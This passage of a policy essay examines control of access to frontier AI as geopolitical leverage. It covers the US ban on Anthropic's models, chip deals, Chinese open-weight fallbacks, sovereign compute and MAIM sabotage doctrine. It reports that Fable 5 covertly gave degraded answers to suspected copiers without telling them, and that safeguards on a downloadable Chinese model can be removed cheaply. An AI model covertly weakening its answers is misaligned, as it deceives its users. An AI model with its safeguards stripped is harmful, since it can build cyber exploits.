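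Politicians reacted strongly partly because broader or more frequent bans might follow. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, but few could have come to depend on it because it had been public for only three days. Users could also return to Anthropic's older models or use OpenAI's. A ban on all American models and cloud services would do far more damage. Even smaller bans would matter if they became frequent. Key (2026) argues in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British companies that build products on American models would then stay a step behind their American competitors.

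### How access returned

On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for a list of organizations, which could then use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated wider access with the government.

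As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) adds that Commerce can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

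Allies were therefore still uncertain when NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8. Stanciuc describes European frustration at having to wait for Washington to decide who could use the best models for cyber defense, though the subject was barely on the official agenda. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to test Mythos.

Two people told CNBC that by mid-July government officials were deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, says the government made these choices through Gold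 Eagle, a program the White House described as voluntary.

Britain's access became uncertain again in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, although comparable American organizations had access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the institute did. The White House had reversed this policy by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

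### Denial or coercion?

Denial withholds a capability from a person or country regardless of what they do. Coercion imposes or threatens a loss to change the target's behavior, so the state using it has to offer the target a way to end or avoid that loss.

The June ban denied allies access to AI. According to officials, diplomats and reporters, Washington asked Anthropic for changes but asked foreign governments for nothing. While the ban was in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals. But Axios, which reported both events, did not describe joining as a condition for lifting the ban. Asked about planned talks with Washington on technology, including frontier models, an EU spokesman said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Brussels evidently thought that Washington might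 demand changes to EU law.

The ban worked as coercion against an American company, whether or not Lutnick intended it to. Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, but it gave the government new privileges after less than three weeks without its best product.

Washington has previously coerced a dependent partner by withholding information. In early March 2025, it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended military aid after a public quarrel between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky. On March 11, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States immediately resumed both. The demand was clear, Ukraine had no good substitute for American help, and the fighting made every day without it damaging. A peacetime ally that lost access to a new AI model for a few weeks would be in a much stronger position than Ukraine was.

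The June ban was also a poor tool for coercing allies because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from citizens, so Americans lost access to the same models. The list that Lutnick introduced on June 26 removed this problem. With a list, a government can give access to one country and withhold it from another, or offer a place in return for a concession. The "trusted partners" scheme could work the same way if Washington attached conditions to membership.

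### What partners have given for chips

American chip policy has involved more explicit bargaining. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could import advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could import almost none. Most other countries, including NATO members such as Poland, could each import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, not counting separate allowances for approved companies. A government could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy.

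The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. A year later, the same department restricted access to Anthropic's models without exempting even the closest allies.

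Trump preferred separate deals. That May, the United States and the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement that could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over nearly three years. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the country. In return, the UAE promised to strengthen safeguards against passing the technology to others and to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as the ones in the UAE. The press reported that October that Commerce had approved the first licenses only after the UAE made firm plans to match the spending with investment in America. In November, Commerce authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each.

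The investment promises are weak evidence of leverage. In March 2025, two months before the chip agreement, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would take about a quarter of the UAE's economic output every year. Governments often count existing plans in such totals, and some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway.

American control over chips and cloud services made G42, an Emirati AI company, give up Chinese hardware. G42 had used equipment from Huawei, and American officials were worried about its Chinese connections. In December 2023, its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. But the UAE did not join an American bloc against China. Its air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in both 2023 and 2024.

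Washington has also used exemptions to reward allies that restrict China. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking machines in 2023 after long negotiations with the United States. In December 2024, Washington extended its own controls to many foreign-made machines but exempted countries with equivalent rules, including Japan and the Netherlands. As long as they kept such rules, these governments could decide for themselves what their companies sold. Their restrictions were an unusually valuable concession because they helped slow the United States' main rival in AI.

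Two later programs rely less on conditions. In July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of an AI exports program to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad. Buyers mainly pay money, but they also come to depend on American suppliers, which could give the United States leverage later. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. In a non-binding declaration, its members promise to cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy and to reduce risky dependence on others. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technology and supply chains exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). This suggests that the summer's disputes did not stop cooperation, although the partners have their own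 reasons to worry about China.

### Who holds the switch?

Companies usually decide who can use their technology, and sometimes they cut off foreign customers without their government telling them to. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after reports that Israel had used its technology for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Two months earlier, it had suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy, citing EU rather than US sanctions, and restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

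A developer can also make its model worse without switching it off. Shortly before the June ban, users discovered that Fable 5 had been giving limited answers to people Anthropic suspected of trying to copy it, without telling them, and Anthropic apologized. A foreign ministry might notice immediately if it lost access to a model, but it could take weeks to realize that the answers had become less useful.

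In June, the government showed that it could overrule a company. It first tried persuasion, and when that failed, it used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control office, told a House committee in July that these letters, unlike licenses, do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said companies now know the government has tools to limit their models if they do not cooperate voluntarily.

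The legal basis for this power is uncertain. Export experts told Reuters it is doubtful that a developer exports anything when people use its AI models remotely. In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what facts supported its warning about military intelligence and whether the department had followed the process that the law sets for controlling new technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). No court ruled on these questions because the government lifted the ban first. Anthropic obeyed the June order at once, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter.

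The government therefore has more power than the company in a confrontation, but it still needs the company to carry out its orders. It also can't easily make a company develop or sell a model, and a long ban would drive away the company's foreign customers and end the dependence Washington wants to exploit. OpenAI had to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages at the White House's request, and Sacks was among those who objected. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes him warning that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

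Allied governments have no say in either decision. Canada and the EU had each reached an understanding with Anthropic by early June, and Lutnick's letter overrode both within days. An ally that wants reliable access needs a commitment from Washington as well as a contract with the company.

### Does control buy alignment or destroy trust?

How much leverage the United States can gain from controlling access depends on how much other countries want American AI. In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Ross Douthat argues that if AI spreads through every economy and the best models are American, Washington will control whether other countries can use them. He mentions a scenario in which the EU has to accept political and economic subordination to the United States or China because it lacks sufficiently powerful models.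 He admits that this may be too alarmist, since Europe has other technologies to bargain with and open-weight models may remain competitive.

European behavior in 2026 gives this argument some support. Allies complained but kept asking for access. On July 1, after the EU had lost access, its spokesman said it wanted to intensify talks about Anthropic's Mythos and could use an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime.

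In a CFR article, Matthew Ferren thinks that abrupt restrictions reduce American influence by discouraging other countries from using American AI. Washington wants these countries to choose American AI over Chinese AI, but he argues that they will not if a developer can secretly weaken a model or the government can withdraw it without warning. He still supports strict limits on China's access to chips and to American companies' methods. He objects to sudden measures against everyone, and wants the government and companies to decide on restrictions openly and consistently.

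The inequality above shows why both sides have a point. The June ban made future threats more believable, which raised p. But it also gave allies a reason to find substitutes, which will lower L, and to expect more disputes with Washington, which raises C. By Drezner's reasoning, an ally will start to resist as a rival would if Washington treats it like one. The quick reversal also lowered T. In the earlier example with no substitute, a government would expect to lose $5 billion from an even chance of a ten-month ban but less than $600 million from a 90% chance of a 19-day ban, so it might simply wait out the shorter one.

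Coercion also requires the target to believe that giving in will help. The allies lost access because of a dispute between Anthropic, Amazon and the White House, and regained most of it when that dispute ended. Nothing the allies did or offered seems to have mattered. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the rules, so that countries would apply similar standards instead of having them "imposed". If access depended on published rules of that kind, allies would know how to keep it.

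Ferren has the better argument about the June ban, but it's too early to tell how much the ban damaged trust. Carney's and Macron's promises to diversify were easy to make, and replacing American models takes years. The chip deals suggest that access can secure cooperation when the supplier offers something new, states its conditions and lets the other side plan around them. The South Korean and Ukrainian cases show that threats can work too, but both countries also relied on the United States for their defense.

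A state that leads in AI could use access to win large concessions from a small ally with no other supplier, such as the removal of Chinese equipment or a change in its technology laws. It would gain less from the EU or Japan, because they make machines and materials that American AI companies need. Controlling allies' access would matter against China mainly if it persuaded them to withhold those machines and materials from China as well.

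## How can other states stop a lead from becoming dominance?

States that lag in AI can defend themselves against hacking or propaganda. They can also use another country's AI, build their own, withhold something the leader needs, form alliances, sabotage the leader's projects, or demand guarantees. These responses can take anywhere from weeks to decades, which matters because a lead could turn into dominance slowly, through years of faster growth, or suddenly, if AI began to speed up its own development.

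### Chinese models as a fallback

A state that loses access to American AI can download a Chinese open-weight model instead. The best evidence that these models are good enough for ordinary work is that American companies often choose them even though they can buy American ones. A seven-month investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives found that companies pick Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that no American open-weight model offers the same performance for the price (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

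IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the investigation. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers, so sales figures don't show how widely businesses use these models.

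DoorDash also estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model that it had built into a larger system. A foreign bank or ministry might need as long to replace an American model with a Chinese one, so the fallback is of little use in the first weeks of a cut-off unless the user has tested it beforehand. The user also needs chips to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, most of the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. One server can handle many users, but a whole country would need thousands of servers.

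In hacking, the fallback has improved quickly. The House committees cite an American developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. A five-month lag is only slightly shorter, but Zhipu's model is much easier to get than Mythos Preview was. Anyone can download it and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, so a state that could not get Mythos Preview in April could have had a rough substitute by autumn.

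The committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. A model may be harder to trace than the equipment was, because developers can rename it and build it into other products. But China's leverage is mainly that it could withhold future models.

### China's draft export controls

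China is preparing to use that leverage. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance.

According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

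- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models

The draft rules exempt technology that is already public, so foreigners can keep the versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 they have downloaded. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and online services, and that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses. But a company would generally need permission to install an unreleased model on a foreign government's servers. The draft also bans exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, so the ability to fall back on hacking may be the first option that other states lose.

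If China stopped releasing open-weight models and nobody replaced them, the fallback they provide would go from four months behind the leading models to 16 months behind after a year. The United States may limit the supply too. In July, the research firm Trivium China said the United States was moving to restrict the use of Chinese models just as China was moving to restrict their export.

### Building their own

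A state can avoid both suppliers by building its own AI. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They suggest measuring it partly by the share of a nation's AI computing power that comes from sovereign sources. A country that owns 100,000 chips and rents 300,000 abroad would score 25%. Ending the rentals would raise its score to 100% but leave it with only a quarter as much computing power.

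China's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is low for training a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about five times as many in 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers often get about 40% of that in training. The table shows how long four sites would take to perform 10²⁶ operations if they did nothing else. It counts each chip in the European projects as one H100, although the planned sites would probably use faster chips.

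| Site | H100-equivalents | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | 24,000 | 121 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, China | 81,000 | 36 |
| One of the EU's planned "gigafactories" | 100,000 | 29 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, United States | About 1.2 million | 2.4 |

Europe therefore already has a machine that could pass the threshold in four months if all its other users gave it up. But Colossus 2 could do 50 such runs in the same time. The difference matters because developers need many experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and other work rather than for the final training of its released models.

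Public programs have so far aimed much lower. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of China's threshold. Canada announced C$2 billion for national AI computing in 2024. If a chip and its share of the data center cost US$50,000, the money would buy about 28,000 chips. The United Arab Emirates could get many more under its deal with Washington, but American companies would run most of them.

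These programs protect a country from losing its AI overnight, but they rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, so the United States could still refuse to sell it the next generation. Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous resources and AI speeds up its own improvement. In 2024, Europe produced three notable models, compared with 40 in the United States and 15 in China.

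Several countries could share the cost of training a frontier model, but joint programs can take a long time to succeed. European governments backed the creation of Airbus in 1970, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Most states would get more protection for their money by running an adapted open-weight model on their own chips than by trying to train a frontier model.

### Withholding what the leader needs

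In 2025, China put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and industrial machinery. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. On April 4, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require licenses to export seven of these metals (listed by the law firm Pillsbury) and some magnets that contain them.

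Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. In June, the two governments agreed on a truce. In July, Washington said it would let Nvidia resume sales to China of its H20 AI chip, which it had stopped in April, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. China had therefore used its control of a mineral to loosen a restriction on its AI industry. The concession was limited, because the H20 was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips, which remained banned from sale to China.

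A second round followed in the autumn. On September 29, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9, China adopted an almost identical ownership rule and announced controls on five more rare earths. The new rules also covered foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, Chen reported for DIGITIMES. Beijing would review exports case by case if the buyer wanted them for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The law firm Freshfields notes in *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies* that these categories closely match those in American export controls on China.

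Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software. Three weeks after China's announcement, the two presidents agreed to another truce. Bruegel's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2025) reports that the United States halved one set of tariffs to 10% and China postponed its October controls. The United States also agreed to hold off on its ownership rule, according to Particle.news' *China Pauses New Rare-Earth Curbs for a Year After TrumpXi Deal*. In November 2026, China extended its pause by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

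China also kept part of its earlier leverage. The White House said in 2025 that new general licenses would effectively remove the April controls, according to Outlook Business's *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies*. But Global Rift reported in December 2026 that exporters still needed case-by-case licenses for the seven metals.

China's retaliation got results within weeks, but it did not end the main American restrictions on AI chips. It also gave China's customers a reason to find other suppliers. After China cut rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian supplier and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. In 2025, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in an American rare-earth producer and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build,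 so China will keep much of its leverage for some time.

Few other states control anything as hard to replace. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or servicing the machines that make advanced chips, but ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop their production too. A 2023 law lets the European Union restrict American companies' access to its market in response to economic coercion, but the procedure can take about a year, and many members would hesitate to provoke the United States because it helps defend them.

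Withholding supplies also does little about the AI a leader already has. An existing data center can operate for years without new rare earths. Retaliation could slow the leader's next expansion, but it might come too late if the leader's existing computers were enough for a breakthrough.

### Combining against the leader or joining it

Political scientists say that states "balance" when they combine against a powerful state and "bandwagon" when they join it. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance, because a state strong enough to protect them is also strong enough to dominate them. Stephen Walt shifted the emphasis from power to threat in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states worry most about a strong country that is nearby, well equipped to attack and apparently aggressive. He found that states balance more often than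 they bandwagon, and that they bandwagon mainly when they are weak and have no useful allies. Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states also join the stronger side to share its gains.

Balancing is usually slow, partly because each state would rather leave the effort to others. After 1890, Germany's growing power brought its rivals together, but France and Russia took until 1894 to form an alliance, and Britain settled its disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Waiting can be disastrous. Prussia stayed out of the coalition that fought Napoleon in 1805. When it went to war with him the following year, he crushed its army within weeks.

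Other states could not match the United States simply by pooling their computers. Even with China included, they had only about a third of the United States' AI cluster performance in May 2025. A coalition would have to use its other strengths, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, Taiwanese and Korean chip factories, Chinese minerals and a large combined market. But it is hard to imagine a coalition that includes both China and Taiwan.

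Walt's theory helps explain why America's allies have not tried to balance against it. Japan and South Korea are close to China, and most European governments fear Russia more than the United States. Some of these allies joined the American-led Pax Silica program even during the June 2026 ban. The leading country can also reward its partners cheaply, because giving them access to an existing model costs far less than building one. China offers rewards too. 谢 and 黄 report that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, would get easier access to some Chinese technology.

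Bandwagoning with the leader gives a state better AI now but makes it more dependent later. Friends of the United States would be more likely to balance against it if it often used its lead against them, because they would start to see it as a threat. The prospect of balancing restrains a leader whose power grows over many years. It would do little to restrain one that pulled far ahead in a few months, before other states could form an alliance, and weak states might then think it safer to join the winner.

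### Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a faster response. They expect great powers to threaten to disable any project that comes close to giving one state dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument is that a rival with superintelligence could dominate other states if it kept control of the technology, and that the AI itself might threaten everyone if the rival lost control. Great powers would therefore sabotage a rival's project before it was finished. Each government, expecting this, would hold back from a bid for dominance. On this view, the situation already exists, although states have yet to recognize it.

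Their scheme escalates in steps. A state would begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly attack data centers or power plants, first by hacking and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to recognize a dangerous project and sabotage it before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may fail to notice a breakthrough, or may launch an attack because of a false alarm. Satellites can show a data center's size but not what its computers are doing.

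False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and a spy agency detects 90% of those but wrongly suspects 5% of the rest. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so almost three quarters of its alarms will be wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI companies is easy and may take only one unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. AI systems could eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site follows the rules, which would protect its secrets. They admit this idea is speculative. Inspections would reduce false alarms, but a state secretly close to a breakthrough would have the most reason to refuse them.

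Timing is also a problem. A state that acts early may attack a harmless project, but if it waits, the leader may already have trained the model and stored copies in several places. If AI were speeding up the leader's research, the leader could extend its lead considerably during even a short investigation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly addresses whether the leader could protect its computers before rivals attacked. Building a large data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This is a good argument against the idea of an invulnerable data center, but it does not help a government decide when to attack.

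Sabotage may only delay a project. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program. An attack on a data center might similarly lead a government to spread its computers out, hide them and work faster.

The greatest danger is escalation. A data center that trains a frontier model may also serve hospitals and banks, so an attack on it could look like the start of a war between nuclear powers. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, prefer hacking to missiles, and build data centers far from cities. They like covert attacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage hard to prove. But if the leading state mistakes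 sabotage for an ordinary fault, it won't learn that it should stop.

Data centers are vulnerable, and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has targeted them with drones. MAIM is therefore a believable enough threat to make the leading state cautious, and it is more useful against a sudden bid for dominance than most other responses. But it would not reliably stop such a bid, and most small states have no means of carrying it out. It also does little against a lead that grows slowly, because a country that gets 2% further ahead each year never gives its rivals an obvious moment to strike.

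### Guarantees from the leader

A state that leads in AI could try to avoid sabotage or hostile alliances by promising not to use its AI against others, but it may have reason to break that promise once it is much stronger. James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and argued that it can lead a declining state to fight early even when both sides would be better off with a deal.

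*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests placing a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had computed or block certain uses, which would let governments offer guarantees about how the chips are used.

A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any major state from getting too far ahead. It could limit the computing power used for training or the total capacity of data centers, require the leader to share its best models, or let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this last option to a less explosive version of MAIM. Each option has gaps. Under a training limit, for example, a country could still gain ground by finding better methods or running more copies of its models.

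Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could pull ahead as long as its AI did not endanger other states. It might promise not to develop weapons that undermined their nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy other powerful offensive weapons. These promises would be hard to check, since nobody knows what weapons AI might invent, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's entire research system.

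Leading states would prefer a sovereignty guarantee because they would give up less. States that are behind would want a balance-of-power guarantee early, because if they waited until an unforeseen weapon appeared, they might be too far behind to bargain.

Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Each bloc could supply its own processor for every device, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every 1,000 devices, chosen at random. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and if it had altered 5,000, the chance would be more than 99%. A secret training run would need thousands of altered devices, so inspectors would probably discover it. But stealing a powerful model might take only one altered device, which they would have a 0.1% chance of finding.

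The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a guarantee without such hardware. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses so that each could still retaliate. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice. By then, Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Chips that accepted new rules only with every party's approval would be harder to abandon than a treaty. A country with its own chip factories could still escape the rules by making unrestricted chips, but this would take time and the others might notice.

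No country could offer a full guarantee of this kind today, because existing AI chips lack the necessary hardware. A limit on total data-center capacity could start sooner, since inspectors would mainly need to track chips. But the United States would have to give up the most, because it has by far the most computing power, and it has little reason to do so unless it fears sabotage or a dangerous race.

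### Slow and sudden shifts

The table gives rough judgments of how soon each response could take effect and how well it would work. Here, a slow shift takes a decade or more and a sudden one takes less than a year.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main cost | Against a slow shift | Against a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Weeks if ready, months if not | Older AI and a new supplier | Good while releases continue | Limited, because the fallback soon falls behind |
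| Sovereign AI | Years | Billions of dollars | Useful for basic services | Too late unless already built |
| Retaliation | Weeks | Lost trade and customers | Good for the few states with the means | Useful only if the leader still needs supplies |
| Balancing | Years | Joint spending and lost favors | Good if the leader looks threatening | Probably too late |
| Sabotage | Days to months | Risk of war | Poor | Possible but unreliable |
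| Guarantees | Years to prepare | Less freedom for the leader | Good if laggards bargain early | Good only if already in force |

If the shift is slow, other states have time to run open-weight models on their own chips, reduce their dependence on American suppliers and jointly threaten retaliation. Together, these measures would probably keep a moderate economic lead from becoming dominance, even if they did not close the gap.

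If the leader's AI capabilities jumped suddenly, most states could rely only on what they had already prepared. Great powers could still try sabotage, and their nuclear weapons would limit what the leader could demand. A smaller country could do little by itself after the jump, so it has the strongest reason to press for guarantees now, while nobody knows whether a jump is coming and the leader still needs other countries' machines, minerals and markets.
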